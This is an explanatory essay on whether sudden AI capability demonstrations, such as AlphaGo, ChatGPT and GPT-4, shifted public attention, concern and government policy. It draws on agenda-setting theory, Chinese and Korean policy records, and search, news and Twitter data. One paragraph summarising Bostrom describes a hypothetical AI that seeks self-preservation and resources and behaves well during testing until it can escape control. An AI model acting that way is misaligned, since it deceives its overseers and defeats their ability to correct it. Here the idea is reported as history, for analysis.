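# Capability shocks as triggers of public and elite concern about AI

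## What is a capability shock, and why might it persuade where argument did not?

A capability shock is a sudden, visible rise in what artificial intelligence (AI) can do, marked by a dated demonstration, announcement or release. The best-known case is the public release of the chatbot ChatGPT by the American company OpenAI on 30 November 2022. Philosophers and computer scientists had by then argued for years that advanced AI could be dangerous, and some had argued that it could cause human extinction, but the subject had not become a regular part of politics. The question of whether a few demonstrations changed that is partly about public opinion and partly about how governments choose which problems to address.

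Incidents, expert warnings and slow trends also move opinion about AI, but they differ from capability shocks. In an incident, an AI system causes harm or acts without authorisation in the real world. In March 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, but the crash did not reveal a new ability. A warning by experts makes a claim without demonstrating a new ability. The open letters of spring 2023 were warnings, although they followed soon after a major release. A slow trend has no specific date. Machine translation improved year after year in the 2010s, and few users could say exactly when it became good. These categories can overlap. When OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, it held back the full version for fear of misuse, so a worried reader may have been reacting to the demonstration or to the warning.

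The reaction can take four forms, which need separate measures. Attention is how much people search for, read or post about AI. A student who looks up a chatbot for help with an essay adds to attention but may not be worried. Concern is how worried people say they are in surveys, and people can report a good deal of it without ever having searched for the subject. Issue priority is how highly people rank AI among the problems that government should deal with, and a worried respondent may still rank inflation first. Policy is what governments do, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts a policy as adopted only once an idea has been chosen over competing ideas and become formal public policy. Officials can begin work on a law with little public attention, as the European Commission did when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. Attention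 can also fail to produce policy. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) notes that school shootings in the United States draw attention and take up agenda space but do not often lead to policy change.

Eight events make up most of the history. The figures for the last two come from METR and the ARC Prize Foundation. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, published *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles called ARC-AGI-3, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September 2026.

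| Date | System and developer | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo (Google DeepMind) | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Continued a short prompt with several paragraphs of mostly coherent text |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Performed new language tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Answered questions and wrote text and code in a free public chat |
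| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Passed a simulated bar examination, by OpenAI's account |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek, China) | Came close to OpenAI's best released reasoning model in mathematics and coding, by DeepSeek's account, with weights free to download |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Completed, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours (METR) |
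| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard test conditions (ARC Prize Foundation) |

These leaps differed in who could see or use them. Spectators could follow AlphaGo's match but could not play against the program. GPT-3 reached mainly researchers and developers, whereas anyone with a browser and an account could try ChatGPT.

### The argument before ChatGPT

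The fullest statement of the danger was *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. His whole argument concerned machines that did not exist. He reasoned that a machine's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, so a very capable system might have no goal that people would recognise as good. Almost any final goal would give such a system reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. If it far exceeded human ability, people might be unable to stop it. Good behaviour during testing would prove little, because a system that could plan would behave well until it no longer had to.

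In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many leading AI researchers. Two years later the institute held a conference at Asilomar, California, that produced 23 principles. One was that planning for catastrophic and existential risks should be in proportion to their expected impact, and another was that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Neither document included draft legislation.

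These efforts did have effects. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) credited Musk's tweet about Bostrom's book with widening the range of opinions that people could voice in public, and he named the computer scientist Stuart Russell's open support as a similar development. But the field could not give policymakers a consistent date. Yudkowsky cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues (2017) of 352 researchers who had presented at two machine-learning conferences. Asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, they gave a 50% chance within 121 years. A random subset, asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, gave the same odds within 44 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that respondents were unable to estimate such dates. A commenter on the essay suggested instead that the first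 group, having just estimated dates for a series of single occupations, may have pushed the final date back to stay consistent.

### How an event could do more

People who ask a chatbot a question and get a competent answer no longer have to take an expert's word that machines can do this. Bostrom's readers could not run such a test. Using a chatbot can also reassure people, because they see its mistakes and may simply find it useful. Even impressed users may not know what to conclude. After ChatGPT's release, one person commenting on Yudkowsky's essay wrote that the chatbot seemed pretty smart in conversation, and asked whether it was already a general intelligence or whether that impression was wrong.

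A release can also change how soon people expect the next one. How much it should do so depends on what they believed beforehand, which another commenter illustrated with a twenty-sided die rolled until a 1 comes up. The chance on each roll is 1/20, so the expected wait is 20 rolls, and it is still 20 immediately before the roll that ends the game. If breakthroughs arrived this way, a person who knew the odds would have no warning of one and could watch many rolls without revising their expectations. A demonstration should shift expectations when it suggests that the odds were better than people had supposed, for instance when a machine does something that forecasters had expected to be ten years away.

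News coverage is a third route. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, observes that dramatic events with vivid images and sympathetic victims fit journalists' norms of newsworthiness, so they are almost certain to get prominent coverage. A product launch, unlike a philosophical argument, gives reporters a date and a company to quote, but it gives them no victims. Birkland draws on work by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that when a public problem gets more attention, the added attention is usually negative. But that finding concerns things people already regard as problems, and coverage of a clever chatbot may be admiring.

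The last mechanism, common knowledge, doesn't require anyone to change their mind. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does too. A legislator who privately worries about AI may stay silent while colleagues seem to find the idea absurd, and a release that the whole country discusses could end that silence. Polls of private worry would then change little, while public behaviour changed a good deal.

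### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have studied for forty years how sudden events draw governments' attention. John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which he based on interviews with people in American health and transport policy. He wrote that statistics seldom make a problem obvious, and that problems "need a little push to get the attention of people in and around ...". In his account, which Birkland quotes at length, the push may be a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policy maker's personal experience.

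Kingdon placed such events within a scheme of three "streams". The problem stream contains the issues competing for officials' attention, the policy stream contains proposals developed by people inside and outside government, and the politics stream includes the balance of parties and the national mood. A policy window is a short period in which all three can be joined. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, emphasize the role of "policy entrepreneurs", people who spend time, energy and resources on joining them. On this account, an event supplies only the problem, which is one of the three things required. Argument and event are therefore less opposed than the opening question suggests, since years of argument may have filled the policy stream with proposals before any release drew attention to them.

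One of Kingdon's own examples is the CAT scanner, an expensive medical imaging machine that became a symbol of rising health costs. He held that such a symbol captures what people already sense vaguely, and so reinforces something already under way rather than starting it. If ChatGPT worked the same way, it made an existing unease more concrete.

Thomas Birkland tightened the definition of a focusing event in 1997 so that researchers could measure such events. DeLeo and colleagues quote him as saying that a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare; it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm; the harm is or could be concentrated on a particular place or community of interest; and policy makers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. ChatGPT's release meets the criteria of suddenness and simultaneity. GPT-3's fits the simultaneity criterion much less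 well, because most of the public did not hear of it when specialists did. A release can meet the harm criterion only through what it suggests about the future, and it is hard to say which community that future harm would fall on.

Birkland gives reason to doubt that a technological change can be a focusing event. He objects to two other scholars' definition, which includes scientific breakthroughs and technological changes, because such changes may seem sharp but tend to build over time. He adds that the literature mostly reserves the term for events outside the main actors' control, such as earthquakes, rather than events they can plan, such as protest rallies. A company does plan its launch, though OpenAI did not control how the world responded to ChatGPT. Birkland's evidence also comes from different kinds of events. *After Disaster* examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear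 accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) drew on natural disasters and industrial accidents to find that most focusing events change the dominant issues on the agenda. Applying that finding to a software release is an analogy that is so far untested.

What happens after the event varies. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Other cases better fit the economist Anthony Downs's "issue-attention cycle", in which people discover a problem with alarm, then lose interest as they learn what a solution would cost. DeLeo and colleagues report research in which policy windows tended to open as experience of a problem accumulated, rather than after single events. They also find that indicators of a problem, if they accumulate fast enough, can put it on the agenda much as a sudden event does. A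 run of AI releases a few months apart might resemble that process more than it resembles an earthquake.

Identifying focusing events by their effects risks circularity. Birkland concedes that nobody can know how focal an event was until its effects have appeared, and his early work allowed two years for this. An analyst who waits for a law to pass and then calls the preceding release a focusing event has not explained why the law passed. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, critics also complain that users of Kingdon's framework use the same terms without agreeing on what they mean.

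### The prediction that no event would be enough

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected no decisive event. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced his essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The essay starts with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill in a questionnaire in a room while smoke seeped in. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference reacted 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Each student looked to the others for signs of alarm and saw people trying to look calm.

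Yudkowsky concludes from this that a fire alarm works mainly by making the danger common knowledge, so that nobody looks foolish by reacting. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire, yet it is the alarm that gets people to leave. He predicted that AI would produce plenty of evidence of danger but no equivalent of the alarm.

His main reason is that people can explain away every sign short of AGI. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned mostly that specialised techniques can win at chess. The first impressive feats will tend to be like this, because they occur where people most overestimated the difficulty. AlphaGo struck him as more serious because its methods were more general, but he granted that anyone could publicly dismiss it as Deep Blue's successor and he could not prove them wrong.

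Yudkowsky also argued that experts would not raise the alarm in time. By his account, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before Fermi oversaw one. Leading AI researchers had written that they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it, when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when their systems impressed them in conversation as a person does. Yudkowsky argued that the first two conditions would hold only at the very end of AGI's development, and that the third would mean AGI had arrived. When he once asked a panel of such researchers for the least impressive feat they were sure AI could not manage within two years, two of them offered an answer after a silence.

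He added what he calls the law of continued failure, the idea that institutions which ignore a plain warning are unlikely to respond well to the next one. This is the weakest part of the case, because Congress failed for years to act on oil spills and then acted after the *Exxon Valdez*. A defender could reply that oil on a beach is harder to dispute than smoke.

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021), the lead researcher on the 2017 survey, answered that fire alarms are the wrong way to think about public discussion of AGI. One commenter read the essay as showing mainly that most real risks never come with an alarm, and thought this made matters worse, because without one people have no established way to create common knowledge. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, so a society could in principle agree on a milestone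 beforehand and rehearse its response.

### What would count for and against each view

If capability shocks work as focusing events, attention should jump within days of a release, and concern should soon start rising faster than before. Officials should cite the release when they act and take up proposals that were already available. Highly visible leaps should raise concern more than equally large ones that only specialists noticed. It would count against the view if concern had been rising at the same rate beforehand, if leaps as visible as ChatGPT had no effect, or if the resulting laws had been in preparation all along. Surveys that repeat a question before and after an event can show when opinion changed but not why, so a rise in concern just after a release is weak evidence by itself.

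A rise in worry would be consistent with Yudkowsky's view. He allowed that researchers might one day say AGI was fifteen years off, and that a social panic might break out, although he expected any panic to rest on poor reasoning and focus on relatively trivial dangers. But he ruled out a sign of AGI that "everyone" would accept. His view gains support if prominent researchers still dispute in public, after each leap, whether it means anything, and if the people who act are mostly those who were already persuaded. It loses support if a release makes it safe for previously silent officials and scientists to say that AGI is close and dangerous, and if burdensome measures follow that they would earlier have been embarrassed to propose. Taken literally, acceptance by "everyone" is too strict a standard, since somebody always dissents. The fairer test is whether enough people came to agree to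 make speaking up safe.

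## What did AlphaGo change in 2016 and 2017?

AlphaGo was a computer program that played the board game Go. DeepMind, a British company that Google had bought in 2014, built it. Between 9 and 15 March 2016 it played five games against Lee Sedol in Seoul and won all but the fourth, according to the encyclopaedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. In May 2017 it won all three of its games in China against Ke Jie, then the world's best player.

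Many people had expected such a victory to take much longer. Quartz reported that as late as 2014 it had seemed another decade away. Go has more possible board positions than there are atoms in the known universe, so a computer cannot win by checking every continuation. DeepMind's engineers instead used neural networks, which learned patterns from records of human games and from games that AlphaGo played against itself. One network proposed promising moves and another estimated which side was winning, so the program could ignore most of the possibilities. In January, the World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016) quoted Lee Sedol, who had heard that the program was strong but expected to win "at least this time". Hyung Gu Lynn of the University of British Columbia, writing when Lee was two games down, noted that the top professionals had predicted an overwhelming human victory.

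Specialists learned about AlphaGo in January 2016, when DeepMind published its method in *Nature* and reported that it had beaten a professional. Most other people found out in March, when it played five games in Seoul. In an excerpt from *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing, writes that more than 280 million people in China watched those games, while most Americans barely noticed them. Search data support his account of Chinese interest. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) cites a Wuzhen Institute report which found that the sharpest rise in 2016 searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's equivalent of Google, came right after AlphaGo's victory.

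### China's "Sputnik moment"

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry producing more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) a year. Ding calculated that even the first target, 150 billion yuan by 2020, was about ten times what a market research firm expected the industry to produce in 2017.

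Many writers trace this plan to AlphaGo's victories, which they call China's "Sputnik moment". Commentators used the label again in 2025 for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit in October 1957, and the United States responded by founding a space agency and subsidising science education. The comparison with AlphaGo holds only if its victories changed what the Chinese government did, and the large television audience for the matches doesn't prove that they did.

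The direct testimony comes mainly from two professors who had advised the government on AI and spoke anonymously to *The New York Times*. In Ding's retelling, they said that AlphaGo made officials reconsider their AI strategy immediately. Quartz repeated their account, as did The Verge's *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI superpower* (2017), which credited the pair with helping to shape the plan. The Council on Foreign Relations has since published the Sputnik comparison as fact. These articles all rely on the same newspaper's interviews, so they don't independently confirm the account. The professors were well placed to know, but their anonymity makes their role in drafting the plan hard to check.

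Kai-Fu Lee describes an "artificial-intelligence fever" that gripped China overnight, though he concedes that the excitement was not quite as great as the American reaction to Sputnik. He also notes that the national AI plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie resigned his last game. But the match was less closely connected to the plan than this timing suggests, because work on the plan had already begun. On 11 March 2017, more than two months before Ke Jie played, the science minister Wan Gang told reporters that Beijing was already drafting it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing to release national artificial intelligence development plan* (2017). Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) describes an even earlier meeting, on 1 September 2016, that founded an expert committee at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The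 science ministry had commissioned the academy to draw up a strategy for leading in AI by 2030. Ding reports that the government banned news outlets from covering the Ke Jie match, perhaps to protect national pride.

The timing of the Seoul match fits better, and there is evidence that officials took notice. In April 2016, thinkers from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission took part in a workshop on the match and its lessons for military command. The workshop is stronger evidence than the professors' recollections because it was held within weeks of the match and had AlphaGo in its title. On 6 March 2017, Lei Jun, the head of the phone maker Xiaomi and a deputy in China's legislature, cited AlphaGo's success when he called for top-down planning of AI, according to *NPC deputy calls for national strategy to develop AI* (Liu, 2017). Lei's company stood to gain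 from government support, and AlphaGo was an example people already knew.

But China was promoting AI before either match. Its three-year AI action plan for 2016 to 2018, *“互联网+”人工智能三年行动实施方案*, implements a 2015 State Council document on integrating the internet with the rest of the economy. According to Ding, the Chinese military increased its AI funding after the Pentagon announced a new technology strategy in 2014, which Chinese analysts followed closely. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) notes that the big Chinese technology firms also invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets. Ding concludes that the 2017 plan formalised a focus on AI that was already widely known.

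His chronology suggests that the government did not change course immediately. In July 2016, four months after the Seoul match, it announced 15 scientific "megaprojects", which receive substantial funding, and AI was not among them. AI was added only in February 2017, under the name "Artificial Intelligence 2.0". *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), published in the journal *Engineering*, made the case for that programme. The article opens with corporate investment, including the roughly 140 AI firms that Google, Microsoft and others had bought since 2011. It then lists AlphaGo among the breakthroughs that had raised expectations, but gives more weight to the spread of the internet, sensors and large collections of data.

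In *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) explain China's AI plan in ways that hardly depend on AlphaGo. Rogier Creemers, of the Leiden Asia Centre, reads the plan as a legacy of central planning, in which Chinese leaders identify the main problem of a period and derive smaller problems from it. At the time, they saw the main problem as productivity that lagged behind the nation's needs, and they had looked to science and technology for the answer since Deng Xiaoping. Creemers compares the plan to a list for Santa, with little about how to get the presents except by spending, and contrasts it with the Moon programme, which had one clear goal. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster add a bureaucratic motive. The science ministry was losing influence, and the plan tied AI to almost all of the ministry's other programmes and gave the ministry a new office.

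Creemers explains the plan's form better than its timing. Planners who always want new technology still have to choose which one to favour and when. American policy may have had some influence on that choice. When the Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI in October 2016, Baidu searches for AI jumped again, and some analysts later noticed similarities between those reports and the Chinese plan. But the expert committee had met a month before the first report came out, so the drafters could have taken ideas from the reports even if the reports didn't prompt the work.

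China's earlier AI programmes do not by themselves refute the Sputnik comparison, since the United States was also building satellites before October 1957. But the comparison lacks evidence that Beijing would have waited much longer without the Seoul match. The record better fits AlphaGo as a symbol that strengthened a policy already under way, which is close to the role Kingdon gave the CAT scanner. AlphaGo probably helped AI's advocates and made the subject more urgent, but too few witnesses support the claim that it caused the plan.

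### What the plan said about danger

The opening section of the State Council's plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), describes AI as a new focus of international competition and a new engine of economic growth. It does not present the plan as a response to a frightening AI system, and it mentions no particular system. It attributes AI's recent progress to the mobile internet, big data, supercomputing and brain science.

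The same section also warns that AI could change employment, violate privacy and create difficulties for law and international relations, and it calls for development that is "safe, reliable, and controllable". Later passages direct officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. By 2025 China was to have its first AI laws and ethical norms, and be able to assess and control AI's security risks. The State Council also wanted designers to be accountable for their systems, and proposed international study of shared problems such as "robot alienation". The passage doesn't explain that phrase. It is the closest these provisions come to Bostrom's worry about machines with goals of their own, but it may mean something quite different.

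According to Ding, this was the first time the Chinese government had outlined AI safety measures, though it gave few specifics. Triolo and Webster thought the attention to law and ethics was unusually farsighted. But a Go program is unlikely to have prompted a list of worries about jobs and privacy. The Western argument about advanced AI had also barely reached Chinese institutions. Of more than 150 people at the Asilomar conference in 2017, only one, Andrew Ng of Baidu, worked for a Chinese organisation.

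That distance narrowed slightly by the end of the year. In November 2017 researchers at the internet company Tencent and a government-linked academy published a book that examined the Asilomar principles in detail and called for strong regulation. At the launch seminar the head of a Beijing law institute urged scholars to address AI's legal problems early, while the dean of Tsinghua University's law school preferred embracing the technology to worrying about it excessively. This discussion came after the plan, and AlphaGo's direct contribution to it is hard to see.

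### South Korea's trillion won

South Korea's president cited AlphaGo as a reason to act. On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game, Park Geun-hye announced that the government would invest 1 trillion won in AI by 2020 (reported as $840 million to $863 million). Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* quotes her as calling the country "ironically lucky" because the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI "before it is too late". She also set up a council to recommend an overhaul of the country's research and development.

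Some of this was probably in preparation already. A Slashdot post by schwit1, *South Korea Commits $863 Million To AI Research After AlphaGo 'Shock'*, relayed a report that the government had "quickly accelerated its plans" and that it was not immediately clear whether the money was new or had already been set aside for AI. The announcement included a research centre with six corporate partners, including Samsung, LG Electronics and Hyundai Motor. According to Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea*, each would contribute about 3 billion won, for a combined total of less than 2% of the headline figure. Officials could hardly have recruited six large companies and found a trillion won in two days. The match better explains the timing of the announcement, and perhaps its size, than the existence of a programme.

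Koreans also voiced fear of what AI could do, which is missing from the Chinese plan. A *Nature* report, reproduced in Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*, describes this concern as widespread. One headline, quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Now it’s personal*, referred to AI's "horrifying evolution", and a Go correspondent recalled a gloomy night on which many people drank. Other Korean newspapers expressed concern that the country was falling behind in an important industry. These accounts come from journalists, often writing within days of the match, and cannot show how many people were afraid or for how long. The government responded to the concern about falling behind by funding research and industry, though some academics complained that the money was going to industry.

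### Washington and London

No Western political leader championed AlphaGo in a comparable way. The Obama administration's first report on AI, published in October 2016, seven months after the Seoul match, put general AI at least decades away and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reported on robotics and AI the same month. It called for a standing commission to examine the ethical and legal questions, but considered it too soon to regulate the whole field. The House of Lords appointed its own committee on AI in June 2017, a month after the Ke Jie match.

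These dates do not show that AlphaGo prompted any of the work. Officials could also mention the program as an example of progress without being alarmed by it, and their October 2016 conclusions do not suggest that a Go match had frightened them. Only 5% of Britons in 2016 named AI as a likely cause of human extinction, so the British public was not thinking much about that risk either.

### Rivalry rather than fear of the machine

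Where AlphaGo did influence governments, it mainly made them want AI of their own. The Sputnik comparison implies this, because Americans in 1957 were alarmed by the Soviet lead, not the satellite itself. AlphaGo harmed nobody, but it showed officials in Seoul and Beijing that the technology worked and that a foreign firm, one of the world's most powerful technology companies, had it. The Chinese military workshop was also concerned with competition, but in weapons and command rather than industry.

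Park and the Chinese advisers who spoke of a Sputnik moment saw AlphaGo's success at a board game as a sign that AI would matter across the economy, and concluded that their countries should build more AI and build it faster. They did not dismiss AlphaGo as another Deep Blue, though Yudkowsky had granted that anyone could.

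## Did ChatGPT and GPT-4 change what people searched for, read and posted?

The public watched AlphaGo play but could use ChatGPT themselves. *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter* (Koonchanok, Pan and Jang, 2023) cites an estimate that 100 million people used ChatGPT in January 2023, two months after its release. TikTok took nine months to reach that number and Instagram took two and a half years. People who try a new product also search for it, read about it and post about it, and researchers have measured all three. These measurements track attention to AI, which people can have without worrying about it.

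### How Google Trends works

Google Trends is a free tool that charts interest in a search term over time. Google takes a sample of searches, divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, and scales the results from 0 to 100, so the chart doesn't show the number of searches. According to the Google News Initiative's *Google Trends understanding the data*, Google scales the results by dividing each point by the highest point on the chart. If "AI" made up 1 in every 1,000 searches in its best week and 1 in every 4,000 a year earlier, the chart would show 100 and 25, whether people made a million searches a week or a billion. If a later week sets a new record, all the earlier scores fall.

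Google Trends shows a term with very few searches as 0 and adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy, so a spike in an obscure phrase may be noise. Results also depend on whether the user picks a "term" or a "topic". Google recommends topics, which include misspellings, other languages and other names for the same thing. It also warns that Trends is no substitute for a poll, because a spike shows that many people searched for something but not why.

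The numbers are relative, so a familiar reference point makes them easier to interpret. *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023), a post for the research group AI Impacts, compared searches for AI subjects with searches for celebrities and other well-known topics. ChatGPT was "more popular than Taylor Swift" by February 2023, according to the post's subtitle.

### Which searches rose, and when

Searches for "AI" overtook searches for "Bitcoin" in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, according to Benzinga's *AI Outshines Bitcoin In Number Of Google Searches*, which relays another outlet's reading of Google Trends. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out that month, but cryptocurrency prices had also collapsed that year, so fading interest in Bitcoin may explain the change as much as growing interest in AI. ChatGPT then widened the gap. In December 2023, a year after the release, "AI"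 stood at 91 on Google Trends' 100-point scale, so interest was still close to its highest.

The size of the first jump is harder to state. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) describes public interest after the launch as several orders of magnitude higher than in the preceding year. A scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100 can't support that claim, because it can't show a difference much larger than a hundredfold. Searches for ChatGPT also have no earlier baseline, since the name was new.

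In Statista's *Interest in OpenAI on Google searches from September 2022 to June 2024*, searches for "OpenAI" spike soon after ChatGPT's release, rise again around April 2023 and peak in the week ending 19 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The boardroom dispute therefore drew more searches for the company than either ChatGPT or GPT-4 had. The April surge is hard to attribute to one cause because GPT-4 came out on 14 March and the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause in AI training on 22 March, so even weekly figures barely separate the two.

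Later searches for ChatGPT suggest routine use rather than alarm. *From Search to GenAI Queries* (2026) tracks American searches for ChatGPT within Google's "Science" category during the 2024–2025 academic year. They rose and fell with terms, examinations and holidays such as Thanksgiving, much as searches for "kinetic energy" did, although the choice of category favours schoolwork.

Researchers have paid much less attention to searches about danger. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) builds an index of public response to AI from 20 American search terms between 2014 and 2023, including "AI ethics", "AI bias" and "AI regulation", but neither "AI safety" nor any phrase about extinction. A LessWrong forum post, *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, reports that searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June, apparently in 2025, and returned to their earlier steady growth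 on 2 August. One reply pointed to a European Union consultation that opened on 6 June 2025, though its dates fit poorly. Public moods seldom change so abruptly, and automated searches are another possible cause, since Google acknowledges that it sometimes leaves them in the data. The steady growth before and after the jump is more credible, and it looks more like a slow trend than a response to any single release.

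### News coverage grew, and so did the share about danger

Ryazanov and colleagues review earlier studies that found newspaper coverage of AI rising from about 2014 to 2016, with a mostly positive tone. They then collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, covering the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The average rose from 132 articles a month to 842, a little over sixfold, although their abstract calls the increase tenfold. BuzzFeed's coverage roughly tripled, while Fox News published only about 1% of its AI articles in the sample before the release. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true growth could be somewhat smaller.

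The researchers measured talk of danger with software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one of these danger-related labels rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Multiplying those shares by the monthly averages gives about 50 articles a month before ChatGPT and about 377 after. The number rose more than sevenfold mainly because the sites published so many more articles about AI.

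The kind of danger described in the coverage changed more than the share of coverage about danger. Two coders each read 200 danger-related sentences from before the release and 200 from after it. In some of the earlier sentences, AI was the remedy for the danger. It was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Much of that increase came from specific abuses such as fraud and cheating in exams. The share of sentences about vague or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31%. Some of these may have concerned extinction, but the coders did not count it separately.

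This comparison can't isolate ChatGPT's effect, because the second half-year ended on 31 May 2023 and so included GPT-4's release, the March open letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, published on 30 May. The share of labels for warnings tripled, but open letters are themselves warnings and may explain part of that rise. Ryazanov and colleagues make no claim about cause.

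*Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) gives monthly figures for headlines about ChatGPT and AI, which help to separate these events. The headlines increased sharply from December 2022 to March 2023, which the study links partly to a run of launches: Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February, then GPT-4 and Google's Bard in March. Coverage was therefore climbing before the first letter appeared. Sanguinetti and Palomo also studied headlines and found more coverage and a more negative tone after ChatGPT's release. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), which summarises their study, adds that regional newspapers drove the increase in anxious headlines.

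### Posts on Twitter

Twitter (now X) allows the most direct comparison between releases. Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, searched for English tweets about AI tools posted from January 2019 to 26 March 2023. After removing retweets, likely bots and ambiguous names, they kept about 3.1 million tweets. The daily averages below are their totals divided by the number of days.

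| System | Counted from | Tweets to 26 March 2023 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 30,397 | 20 |
| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | 237,190 | 233 |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 1,751,065 | 15,000 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 245,174 | 19,000 |

GPT-4 drew more tweets in 13 days than GPT-3 had in almost three years. GPT-4's daily average can't be fairly compared with ChatGPT's, because it covers only the first days after release, when interest is usually strongest. ChatGPT had also already attracted an audience for GPT-4. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) reports between 10,000 and 100,000 tweets a day mentioning ChatGPT across 14 languages, while earlier tools, including the image generators of 2022, had peaked at 10,000 a day.

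Interest in ChatGPT came in waves. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets that 1.6 million users posted between 30 November 2022 and 1 February 2023. About a fifth of the users joined in during the first 12 days. Activity fell from mid-December until the new year. It rose again in January without any new leap in what the chatbot could do, after reports of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and of a paid version.

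Few of these tweets were negative. Rauchfleisch and colleagues classed 51.0% as neutral towards ChatGPT and 30.6% as positive, which leaves about 18% negative. Koonchanok and colleagues found similar shares in 314,645 tweets with the hashtag #ChatGPT, posted from 5 December 2022 to 10 June 2023, with 46% neutral, 35% positive and 19% negative. They compared their software's results with 1,000 tweets they had labelled by hand and found that the software probably understated the negative share.

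Attitudes to AI tools on Twitter varied by occupation. Miyazaki and colleagues inferred users' jobs from their profiles and found that people in most of the 30 occupations were more positive in tweets about AI tools than in their ordinary tweets. Illustrators were by far the most negative, chiefly because developers had trained image generators on artists' work without consent. Text generation provoked similar anger on 10 December 2022, when a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. Rauchfleisch and colleagues record a wave of criticism from writers, editors and art directors.

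The studies disagree about whether opinion became more negative. Koonchanok and colleagues found that the share of negative tweets fell from 21.75% in December to 13.94% in early June. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that the discussion became more critical over its first two months, which they attribute to changes in who was taking part. Programmers tended to join early, while people whose jobs depend on writing joined later and were less positive. The different periods may explain some of the disagreement. The hashtag may also contribute, because enthusiasts and marketers probably use it more than critics do.

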